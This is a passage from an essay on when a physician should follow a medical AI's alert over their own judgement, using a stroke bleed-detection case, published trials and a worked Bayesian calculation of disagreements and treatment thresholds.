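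The comparison with drug trials is weakest in the outcome measured. Drug trials often measure what happens to patients. The 8% benefit of thrombolysis, for example, is a difference in how many people recover. The Geneva study measured whether the software agreed with a senior radiologist, and a correct alert helps the patient only if someone acts on it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 trial by Carlile and colleagues in a working emergency department. The software read chest X-rays for COVID-19 pneumonia with high accuracy and showed heat maps to 45 physicians, who did not change their diagnoses.

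So "validated" usually means less for a detector than for a drug. This is a reason to improve validation by, for example, testing each new version, testing it locally and tracking how patients fare. It gives little reason to demand explanations, since a physician can't learn from a heat map on one scan that the detector misses a third of bleeds at this hospital. An explanation might help with an isolated failure. If the highlighted area lies outside the brain, for example, something has clearly gone wrong.

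### Reasons for the output and reasons for relying on it

A physician who asks why they should believe an alert can get two kinds of answer, and can have either without the other. One explains what led the software to its output, such as that the model gave most weight to a particular region. The other gives a reason to rely on the output, such as that about 63% of the system's alerts in similar patients are correct (the Geneva figure).

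The physician's reason for relying on the system has to fit the output. If a detector catches 95% of cases of a given type of bleed, that figure is its sensitivity, which gives more support for trusting the system when it reports no bleed than when it raises an alert.

Reasons given for an output have a weakness that Holm calls the interpretability gap. A heat map shows which area of an image influenced the output, but not which feature of that area did. Clinicians tend to assume it was whatever they would have found important themselves. A map that highlights a bright spot on a head scan may look the same whether the spot is fresh blood or an old calcium deposit, and a physician who expects blood will probably read it as blood.

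Critics also object that these explanations may not give the system's actual reasons, because a separate method produces them after the fact. Holm answers that the ideal gas law is also a simplification, yet it helps people understand real gases. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* likewise argues that approximate explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions. But physicists can rely on the gas law because they have measured where it holds and fails. Heat maps would need similar testing before clinicians could rely on them in the same way, and specialists often don't find them convincing. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the heat maps 45.8% of the time.

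A highlighted scan slice can also help without explaining how the system reached its output. If it leads the physician to see the blood for themselves, it doesn't matter whether the highlighting accurately reflects how the model works.

The reasons a physician owes other people depend on what those people need to do. The neurosurgeon needs to know that the software flagged a bleed, where it flagged it, that the physician couldn't see one, and how often such alerts are false. Knowing the model's internal weighting would add little, though an engineer investigating a run of false alarms may well need it.

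Patients need reasons that bear on their choice. Durán and Jongsma hold that physicians should be able to explain what the proposed treatments would mean for the patient, rather than how the algorithm works. This answers much of Holm's breast cancer case, because the patient who asks "why" is largely asking how the treatments compare, and ordinary medical evidence may answer that. Holm's demand is strongest where the system recommends something drastic and nobody has independent evidence for it. The stroke case differs because there are independent medical reasons not to give the drug to a bleeding patient.

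*What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* asks for more than informing patients. It argues that clinicians should treat them as "fellow workers" in interpreting an output. This stroke patient can't speak, but a relative might know about a previous scan at another hospital, and that could change how much weight the alert deserves. The physician can tell the relative that the software has reported a possible bleed, that it is wrong in more than a third of such cases, and that waiting for the radiologist has a cost. None of this requires knowing how the network works. (Whether the law demands interpretable outputs is a separate question.)

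### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong outputs

Even if physicians don't owe anyone an explanation of the system's output, an explanation would be worth having if it helped them catch false alerts. An explanation can do this only if it tends to look different when the alert is false. If it is equally convincing whether the alert is true or false, it should not change the physician's confidence in the alert.

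Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the model's was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the sources kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 such cases. Those who thought at least one source supported the model's answer kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

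Physicians may still have reason to consider citations. When physician and model disagreed and one of them was right, the model was right in 121 of 144 cases where the citations appeared to support its answer, and in 50 of 75 where they didn't. Deferring to an answer that seemed well supported was therefore sensible, but it sometimes failed, and the citations didn't show physicians when. Chanda and colleagues also didn't assign good and bad citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed well supported may simply have been more plausible.

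In a randomised experiment by Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw the same AI scores, and about half also saw heat maps. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% without. The radiologists with heat maps followed correct outputs more often (82.1% against 72.4%), but they overruled wrong ones less often (50.8% against 57.7%). The AI's published accuracy implies that it was wrong on only five of the images, so the lower rate of overruling is weak evidence that heat maps did harm, and it is no evidence that they helped radiologists catch errors.

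Senoner and colleagues ran a parallel experiment with factory workers inspecting circuit boards, where heat maps did help people catch wrong outputs (96.9% against 86.4%). Perhaps a missing component is obvious once someone looks at the right spot, while a faint lesion or a thin layer of blood may not be.

The wider evidence on explanations for AI that reads medical images is mostly discouraging. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies and found that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the AI in 24 of 33 assessments. Only six studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong outputs. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the stronger studies in the review, Jin and colleagues (2024) had 35 neurosurgeons grade brain tumours. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a heat map, but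 the gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer diagnosis and found that more detailed explanations made them less accurate than the simplest AI output did.

Explanations also don't reliably reveal that a system is biased. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. A biased AI with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias.

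Clinicians still want explanations. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) reports that 88% of 33 surveyed physicians agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, yet half of the participants trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* said that the heat map "helps boost my confidence". This is good only if confidence rises more for correct outputs than for wrong ones. Otherwise, explanations may increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking.

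In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, the two studies that found a safety benefit were both by Cabitza and colleagues. Instead of relying on an ordinary heat map, one showed ten clinicians evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed 16 clinicians similar past cases. Accuracy in the second study rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both methods make clinicians compare alternatives, which may be why they worked, but the samples are tiny. Experience may also matter. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians gained most from explanations and experts did not benefit significantly. An emergency physician who seldom reads head scans alone may therefore have more to gain than a radiologist.

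### How much explanation a physician can use in minutes

The radiologists in the experiment by Senoner and colleagues spent about ten seconds on each X-ray, whether or not they had a heat map. This may mean that heat maps are easy to take in, or that the radiologists hardly examined them. An eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), which Ud Din and colleagues also discuss, found that physicians paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, which gives some support to the second explanation.

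Reading longer material takes the physician's attention away from the patient. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, gave 228 critical care physicians difficult written cases, and the median decision took 106 seconds. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, others saw a few options to consider, and others saw a list of options to avoid. The AI performed poorly on these cases, and always following the single recommendation would have produced the best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation still chose the best treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid.

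Sivaraman and colleagues tested ways of presenting advice, not explanations of it, and none of the formats differed significantly from working without AI. Still, their results count against the assumption that physicians check a system's advice better when it gives them more information. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient, and most of them had seen the single recommendation. Several physicians who saw multiple options were confused when the options conflicted.

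The physician in the stroke case has time to check whether the bright area on a highlighted slice looks like blood, but not to read a long account of the model's reasoning. There is little reason to think such an account would help. If the product sends only a notification, the physician has to rely on what they already know about how often its alerts are false.

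## What the comparisons of AI and physicians show

Before the patient arrives, a physician knows about a system mostly from published studies, and the best-known recent ones found that AI diagnosed better than physicians. The studies differ in how closely they reflect patient care. Many test the AI and physicians on written cases. Some use the records of real patients whose final diagnosis is already known. Others give the system to some physicians but not others, and a few trials measure deaths, disability or time to treatment. The physician with the stroke patient would learn most from a trial that measures such outcomes, but studies of written cases are much easier to run, and many claims that AI beats doctors are based on them.

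### Solving written cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* regularly publishes difficult cases for its readers to solve, and researchers have tested diagnostic software on them since the 1950s. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave 143 of these cases to o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model's list of possible diagnoses included the correct one in 78.3% of cases, but ranked it first in only 52%. A list with the correct diagnosis in fourth place can help a physician who is stuck, but it is much less useful to one deciding whether to drop a diagnosis they already have.

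A published case also presents the relevant facts already selected, whereas a physician has to find them. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tried to fix this by turning 304 cases from the same journal into simulated encounters. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests. One language model has the full case and provides a finding only on request. If the real patient never had the test ordered, the first model generates a plausible result. Another model marks the final diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the published one.

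Using one AI to mark another's answers is probably not a serious weakness. Physicians re-marked 112 of the answers and disagreed with the automatic marker on five, four of which they thought it had marked too strictly.

Nori and colleagues built MAI-DxO, which has a language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom is assigned to argue against the leading diagnosis. In the newest results, from *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026), MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the very hard journal cases, and generalist physicians with reference materials were right on 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

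The gap is smaller on the typical cases, as one would expect, since the journal picks cases that are hard for physicians. But 33 percentage points is still a very large gap, and it would be unreasonable to put all of it down to the artificial setting. The physicians' side of the comparison does seem to depend on the conditions, though. In the 2025 version of the study, physicians averaged 20% on the journal cases, against 36% in the newer one. (The two versions may also have differed in other ways, such as which physicians took part.)

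The simulation charges for each test in dollars, but no patient gets worse while the physician waits for a result, so it leaves out most of what makes care urgent. *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

Several other studies replace the written case with an actor who plays the patient. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight comparisons of AI and physicians with the main limitation of each. In one of them, by Tu and colleagues (2025), 20 primary care physicians and a Google model interviewed the actors by text chat. The model's first diagnosis was correct in 78% of scenarios and the physicians' in 66%. The physicians weren't used to working by text chat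 and couldn't see the patients, so they were in a worse position than a physician who can see, for example, that a patient's right arm has gone limp.

A high score on written cases also doesn't mean the system's advice is safe to act on. The same supplement describes a test by Wu and colleagues (2025), who gave 31 language models 100 real requests from primary care doctors for specialist advice. The models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, and a model's score on existing AI and medical benchmarks only moderately predicted its safety.

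### Reading the records of real patients

Brodeur and colleagues also ran an experiment more relevant to a physician on a night shift, using the records of 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Two experienced internal medicine physicians and OpenAI's o1 model each read what the record contained at three points in the patient's stay and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked whether a list came from a human or a machine, they usually said they couldn't tell.

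The table shows how often each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

| Point in the patient's stay | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Evaluation by the emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model and both physicians improved as information came in, and the first physician nearly caught up with the model. The model led that physician by nine patients at triage, eight at the next stage and two at admission. It led the second physician by 13, 15 and nine patients at the same three stages. So the model's advantage, at least over the better physician, was smallest when the hospital knew most about the patient.

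The same figures show that both physicians did better with the information available at admission than the model did with the information available at triage. If a hospital runs a language model when a patient arrives, and the physician comes to disagree with it after examining the patient and getting the blood results, the comparison at triage no longer applies. The physician should run the model again with the new findings, or at least not treat its earlier answer as coming from a better diagnostician.

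The experiment has other limits. Even at triage, where the model did well by comparison, its full list of suggestions left out the correct diagnosis in a third of patients. The two scorers gave the same mark only 54% of the time. The physicians were internists reading a record, not emergency physicians at the bedside, and nobody looked at a scan. Brodeur and colleagues add that emergency decisions are often about how urgently a patient needs care, where to send them and what to do immediately, more than about the correct diagnosis.

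Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, let an AI system run the whole work-up. The system, MIRA, works inside a simulated electronic health record. It interviews a simulated patient, orders tests, reads the results and proposes treatment. The simulated patient's answers come from a real patient's notes. MIRA reached the diagnosis recorded at discharge in 87.8% of 311 cases. Four board-certified physicians working in the same simulation scored 78.1%, and a group of six that included four residents scored 71.1%.

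That average covers eight conditions, not including stroke, and MIRA's advantage varied widely among them. In pancreatitis, it scored 95.2% against 78.6% for the board-certified physicians. There was hardly any difference for a clot in the lung or an inflamed gallbladder, and none for pancreatic cancer. Most of the ten-point overall lead came from other diseases, so a physician who disagrees with a system like MIRA about a possible lung clot can't assume that lead applies.

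Every patient in the comparison also had one of the eight conditions. The study therefore shows how often MIRA recognises pancreatitis in people who have it, but not how often it would diagnose pancreatitis in the many people who arrive at an emergency department with stomach pain but have something else. Without that figure, the physician can't tell what share of MIRA's pancreatitis diagnoses would be wrong.

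Ferber and colleagues drew their cases from a research database whose records also come from Beth Israel Deaconess, one of the few hospitals that release such records. Two prominent 2026 comparisons in emergency care therefore reflect the patients, note-taking habits and testing practices of the same hospital, which makes their results less independent than they look.

### Physicians with the system

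A physician at the bedside has the system available and can use it well or badly, rather than having to choose between handing over to it and working without it. Randomised trials that give a system to some physicians and not to others come closer to this situation, although the main ones still use written cases.

Brodeur and colleagues reused the results of one such trial, by Goh and colleagues (2025), in which 92 physicians answered questions about how to manage five patients. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 41%, which was higher than the 34% for physicians with only conventional resources but no higher than the 42% for GPT-4 alone.

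Two other trials in the *Nature Medicine* supplement tested diagnosis. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians six cases and scored their diagnostic reasoning. McDuff and colleagues (2025) gave 20 physicians cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and checked whether the right diagnosis was among their first ten suggestions. (The supplement's figures for the management trial differ slightly from the medians above.)

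| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues (2025), diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

The 2024 trial gives the track-record argument some of its best support. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored barely higher than those without it, and 16 points below the model working alone. They would apparently have gained most of those points by copying its answers. *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026), a summary of a *JAMA* article, raises the general possibility that physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model.

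But the scores of physicians who had access to the model don't show whether they overruled a correct answer or never obtained one. A physician who typed in a vague question may have received a vague reply, whereas the researchers gave the model the full case.

Six cases is also a very small sample. When Brodeur and colleagues ran o1-preview on the same six, its median score was 97%, against 74% for physicians with conventional resources, and even that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

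Physician review can also raise accuracy if the system performs worse than the physician. In the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who saw the AI's single recommendation chose the best treatment far more often than they would have by always following it. The Geneva bleed detector also performed worse than the radiology residents. Whether AI does better alone or under a physician's supervision depends on how good each is at the task and whether the physician can recognise the system's mistakes.

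### The age of the tested models

Most of the language models in these studies are older than the ones now in use. McDuff and colleagues tested a version of Google's PaLM 2, and MIRA ran on GPT-4o and o1-preview. The Decoder pointed out in *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* that the models behind MIRA and a Google system in the same journal were already outdated when the papers appeared. Publication delays are part of the reason. Brodeur and colleagues submitted their paper in June 2025, and *Science* published it in April 2026.

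The choice of model can affect a study's results more than anything else about the study. On the five management cases where GPT-4 scored 42%, o1-preview scored 89%. A physician who concluded from the GPT-4 trial alone that language models are mediocre at choosing treatment would have been badly out of date.

Current models probably beat every published figure on written cases. But the improvement between generations wasn't uniform even in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, where o1-preview was not statistically significantly better than GPT-4 at listing the diagnoses that a physician cannot afford to miss. A hospital may well still be running an old model after a better one is released, so the physician has to know which version it uses.

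### Trials that followed the patients

Accuracy matters to the stroke patient only because it affects what the physician does. The randomised trials that measure this effect mostly test alerts, and their results are more modest than one might expect from the accuracy studies.

In *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, Arabi and colleagues (2024) switched on a sepsis alert in 45 wards at five Saudi hospitals, in random order. About 60,000 patients took part. After statistical adjustment, patients in wards with the alert were about 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days. Instead of machine learning, the alert used a score based on fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion, which any physician could work out at the bedside.

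That score presumably saved lives by getting someone to look at the patient sooner, not by diagnosing better than a physician. A fall in deaths after a hospital introduces an alert is therefore good evidence for having the alert, but it isn't evidence that physicians should accept the alert's conclusion over their own once they have seen the patient.

The same caution applies to trials of AI. In the ARISE trial (2024), software in Taiwan read the electrocardiograms of about 43,000 patients and alerted cardiologists to heart attacks that required reopening a blocked artery at once. Among emergency patients who had the artery reopened, the median time from arrival to treatment was 82 minutes with the alert and 96 without it. Very few of the 43,000 were having such a heart attack, so the comparison of times rests on a much smaller group.

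*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of software that used electrocardiograms to predict which hospital patients were likely to die, and warned their physicians. The trial covered 39 physicians and 15,965 patients. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the alert group and 4.3% in the control group, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients, but the results are also consistent with almost no benefit. Most of the effect was in patients the software had rated as high-risk, who also received more intensive care.

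This is a benefit to patients that none of the accuracy studies can show. But the software predicted a risk of death without naming a disease. A physician who responded by re-examining the patient or moving them to intensive care was taking the warning seriously, and may not have had a diagnosis of their own to abandon.

The trial closest to the stroke case is reported in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023). Four stroke centres in the Houston area introduced software that alerts the stroke team on their phones when it detects a blocked large artery. The centres started at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients whose clots were removed through a catheter, the procedure began about 11 minutes sooner after arrival when the software was in use.

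The time to thrombolysis didn't change, however. The researchers also found no difference in how many patients were living independently 90 days later, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The trial therefore provides little evidence about whether the software helps patients recover, and a physician can't cite it as proof that it does.

These trials compared having an alert with not having it. None compared following an alert with rejecting it when the physician had reached a different conclusion. The results average over physicians who agreed with the alert, ignored it, or looked again and changed their minds, and an unknown number who followed it against their own judgement. The effect in that last group could be larger than the average, or negative.

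### What can happen at a new hospital

A system can also lose much of its accuracy outside the hospitals where its developers built and tested it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted a sepsis prediction model that Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, included in its software. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) checked the model against about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

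One measure of how well Epic's sepsis model ranks patients is the probability that it gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in Michigan the value was 0.63.

At the alert level Wong and colleagues examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and about 88% of its alerts were false. It also added little to what the clinicians had noticed themselves. The patients it flagged who hadn't received antibiotics in time made up only 7% of those with sepsis. Accuracy may have fallen partly because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic has since revised the model, so these figures describe the older version.

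A physician in Michigan who relied on Epic's published accuracy would have had a documented but false reason for following an alert. They could hardly have discovered the error alone, because finding it took tens of thousands of patient records. Checking a system on local patients is the hospital's job, and a physician whose hospital hasn't done it has much weaker grounds for relying on the developer's figures. The Geneva bleed detector's results varied from one study to the next, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to sepsis or to one company.

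### How researchers should report that AI did better

In *Ethical guidance for reporting and evaluating claims of AI outperforming human doctors*, Drogt and colleagues (2024) argue that these claims often lack specificity, context and empirical grounding. They want researchers, editors and reviewers to hold them to a higher standard. Their advice would rule out summarising the Boston emergency experiment as "AI diagnoses better than doctors". It would be more defensible to say that o1 included the right diagnosis in a list of up to five more often than two internists did, when all three had only the text of 76 patients' records from one hospital.

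The wording of that paper changed a lot between versions, while the data barely changed. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) titled the first version *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* and described "consistent superhuman performance in every experiment", but they also reported that o1-preview did not list significantly more cannot-miss diagnoses than physicians. In the *Science* version, they dropped "superhuman" from the title and acknowledged in the discussion that the newer models didn't always improve robustly on the older ones.

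Trials also have reporting guidelines. According to *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, CONSORT-AI covers how people interacted with the system, and DECIDE-AI covers early tests in clinics, including safety and human factors. A physician reading a trial should look first for the part on interaction, which may show whether the clinicians saw the output before or after forming their own view, and what they did when they disagreed with it.

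### From the average to this patient

Even if an AI system diagnoses better than physicians on average, a physician needs further premises to conclude that it is better placed than they are to answer a particular question about a particular patient. Each kind of study fails to establish a different one of these premises.

| Evidence | Premise that it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Written cases | The system does as well when the information is incomplete and nobody has tidied it up |
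| Records read afterwards | The physician at the bedside knows no more than the physicians who read the records |
| Physicians with and without the system | The benefit came from acting on the output when the physician disagreed |
| Trials that count outcomes | Accepting the alert's conclusion helps, and not only the extra attention it brings |
| Tests at the physician's own hospital | This patient resembles the hospital's other patients |

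It is hard for a physician to establish whether an AI system is better than they are, because physicians differ in skill. At admission, o1 was about as good as one of the two Boston physicians and clearly better than the other. Most emergency physicians also don't know their own error rate on head scans, because a patient whose small bleed they missed may turn up at another hospital or recover without anyone noticing the error. The best available substitute is the average error rate of clinicians with similar training. For the physician in the stroke case, a study of emergency clinicians, such as the one by Novak and colleagues, is therefore more useful than any comparison with radiologists.

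The premise about the question excludes most of the impressive results above. Brodeur and colleagues tested language models on text, so their findings give no reason to trust a bleed detector. A physician could have excellent evidence that AI is better than they are at finding the cause of an unexplained fever, but no evidence that it is better at detecting blood on a scan.

An average can also hide a group in which the system does worse than physicians. In an invented example, 20 of 100 patients have had brain surgery. Among the 80 who haven't, the system reads 95% of scans correctly and the physician 80%. Among the 20 who have, the system reads 60% correctly and the physician 85%. Overall, the system is right for 88 patients and the physician for 81. But a physician who knows that a patient has had brain surgery would be wrong to rely on the overall figures, because the physician is more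 accurate than the system for such patients.

This reasoning is easy to abuse, because a physician who wants to reject an alert can always find something unusual about the patient. The difference has to affect how well the system or the physician performs, and there should be some evidence or a plausible mechanism for that effect. Otherwise, the average for the most similar group with decent data is still the best estimate. For the stroke patient, that means the Geneva figures for people with a suspected blocked artery, not those for all patients.

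A physician who can't establish all these premises may still be permitted to follow the alert. Requiring every physician to follow it would be justified only if the premises held for nearly all the physicians and patients covered, including the most skilled reader in the department and the patient with the unusual scan. Evidence that an AI system outperformed two internists or ten German physicians on average is far from enough to establish that.

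Even in a well-matched comparison, average accuracy combines the many patients on whom the physician and the system agree with the few on whom they disagree. A system that is right more often overall is not necessarily right more often about those few.

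## How to calculate who is likely to be right in a disagreement

When an AI and a physician disagree on a yes-or-no question, such as whether there is blood on a scan, the more accurate of the two is right in most of their disagreements overall. But in any single case, the physician faces only one kind of disagreement, in which either the AI reports a bleed and the physician doesn't, or the reverse. The more accurate reader can be right nine times in ten in one kind and still be wrong most of the time in the other.

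### The stroke case in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented but close to measured ones. Suppose 10% of patients like the one in the stroke case are bleeding (the Geneva figure was 8.9%). The AI's sensitivity is 95% and the physician's is 80%. Both have a specificity of 96%, so each raises a false alarm in 4% of the patients who aren't bleeding.

Suppose also that their errors are independent, given the patient's true condition. The AI then finds 95% of the bleeds that the physician misses, just as it finds 95% of the bleeds that the physician sees. Likewise, a harmless bright spot that fools the physician is no more likely than any other to fool the AI. In 100,000 such patients, the results would be:

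| Who reports a bleed | Patients with a bleed | Patients without | Probability of a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 7,600 | 144 | 98.1% |
| Only the AI | 1,900 | 3,456 | 35.5% |
| Only the physician | 400 | 3,456 | 10.4% |
| Neither | 100 | 82,944 | 0.1% |

The AI reads 95.9% of the scans correctly and the physician 94.4%. They disagree on 9,212 scans, and the AI is right on 5,356 of those, or 58%.

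If the numbers were different but the AI were still the more accurate reader, it would still be right in most of the disagreements. When two readers disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. Each reader's total of correct scans is the number both read correctly plus the number of disagreements in which that reader was right. The first number is the same for both, so the reader with the higher total must have been right in more of the disagreements. This doesn't require independent errors, but both accuracy figures must come from the same patients.

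The comparison also has to use overall accuracy, not sensitivity. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* compared an AI system with routine radiology reports on 495 scans. The AI detected 95.9% of the bleeds and the reports 91.9%, but the AI wrongly flagged 15.4% of the clean scans and the reports 3.7%. These rates work out to 441 correct scans for the AI and 468 for the reports, so the reports were right in most of the disagreements despite missing more bleeds.

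With more than two possible answers, the more accurate reader is still right in more disagreements than the other, but may be right in fewer than half because both can be wrong. Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, had 13 ear specialists and trainees choose among three answers for each of 100 images, first alone and three months later with the AI's answer. The clinicians' first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. Their final diagnosis was correct in 95.9% of the cases where they then accepted the AI's answer and 31.7% of those where they rejected it. These figures may overstate the case for accepting, because the researchers had left out every image on which two specialists disagreed, and those are presumably the images where a clinician would have the best grounds for an objection.

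### Why it matters who reported the bleed

In the stroke case, only the AI reports a bleed, and the probability that the patient is bleeding is 35.5%, so the AI is probably wrong even though it is the better reader. When only the physician suspects a bleed, the probability is 10.4%, so the AI is right about nine times in ten. A physician who knows which situation they are in doesn't need the 58% figure, which is the AI's average chance of being right across both.

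When only the AI flags a bleed, it is so often wrong partly because bleeds are rare, as in Geneva, and partly because the physician's clean reading is evidence against a bleed. Before the physician reads the scans, 9,500 of the AI's 13,100 alerts, or 73%, are correct. The physician also finds most of the real bleeds, so looking only at scans where the physician found nothing removes most of the correct alerts and leaves nearly all the false ones.

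The published share of correct alerts overstates how likely an AI's alert is to be correct when a competent reader has already looked and seen nothing. When a Geneva resident had seen no blood, only about 6% of the software's alerts were correct (six bleeds to about a hundred false alarms), compared with 73% of its alerts overall.

If the physician reports a bleed and the AI doesn't, the two readings almost cancel out. The physician reports a bleed in 80% of patients who have one and 4% of those who don't, so a positive report multiplies the odds of a bleed by 20. The AI gives a negative result in 96% of patients without a bleed and 5% of those with one, so its negative result divides the odds by about 19. The patient's risk is therefore still roughly 10%, as it was before anyone read the scan.

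These results are sensitive to the inputs. If the patient belongs to a group in which 20% are bleeding, perhaps because they take blood thinners, the probability of a bleed rises from 35.5% to 55% when only the AI flags one, and from 10.4% to 21% when only the physician suspects one. If the AI's specificity is 99% instead of 96%, an alert from the AI alone is right 69% of the time, even if only 10% of patients are bleeding, as first assumed. The conclusion that the AI is probably wrong therefore depends on its 4% false alarm rate, and a hospital with a better detector should expect a different answer.

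The calculation also treats every alert as equally strong. If the detector gives a confidence score, an alert that barely passes the cut-off should be given a probability of being right below 35.5%, and a very confident one should be given a higher probability. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that reducing graded results to positive or negative biases this kind of calculation against testing.

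### How likely a bleed must be before the physician withholds the drug

A 35.5% chance of a bleed may justify withholding the drug, even though a bleed is less likely than not. To decide, the physician compares that chance with an action threshold, the probability of a bleed above which withholding has the better expected result. Pauker and Kassirer published a method for calculating such thresholds in 1975, and the idea still appears in reference works such as MSD Manuals' *Clinical Decision-Making Strategies*.

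Let *p* be the probability of a bleed. Let *B* be the benefit that a patient without a bleed loses if the physician withholds the drug, and *H* the harm that the drug does to a patient with a bleed. Withholding is a mistake only if there is no bleed, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *B*. Treating is a mistake only if there is a bleed, so its expected loss is *p* × *H*. Withholding is better when the second number is larger, which happens when

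*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

*Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* gives the usual version, in which a physician treats a disease if its probability exceeds 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*). The two formulas agree if the "disease" is a stroke without a bleed.

If the harm is four times the benefit (*H* = 4*B*), the threshold is 20%. When only the AI flags a bleed, the risk is 35.5%, which is above the threshold, so the physician should withhold the drug. When only the physician suspects a bleed, the risk is 10.4%, which is below the threshold, so the physician should treat. The physician follows the AI in both cases, but in the first does so without accepting that there is a bleed, because a bleed is still less likely than not.

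If the harm is nine times the benefit (*H* = 9*B*), the threshold falls to 10%. The physician still withholds after the AI's alert, but now also withholds on their own suspicion, even though the more accurate AI has found nothing and has a 90% chance of being right. In this second case, the physician's judgement prevails because they are the one warning of the worse outcome.

With these error rates, the physician should follow the AI in both kinds of disagreement when *H* is between about 1.8 and 8.6 times *B*. Below that range, the physician should treat in both cases, and above it, they should withhold treatment in both. At no value of *H* should the physician follow their own reading in both cases.

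*H* is hard to estimate because no one could ethically run a trial to measure it. By the stroke guideline's estimate, the drug produces about eight extra good recoveries per hundred patients, so *H* = 4*B* would mean that it does equivalent harm to 32 of every hundred bleeding patients, and *H* = 9*B* would mean 72. Two careful physicians might reasonably choose different values, and in the mirror case they would then treat the patient differently even if they agreed completely about the AI's accuracy. A risk of 10.4% is also so close to a threshold of 10% that a small change in the inputs could reverse the decision. Either course is therefore permissible in this case.

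### When the physician and the AI miss the same bleeds

The least realistic assumption in the example is that the physician and the software make errors independently. A thin layer of blood against the skull is hard for either to detect, and movement during the scan blurs the image for both.

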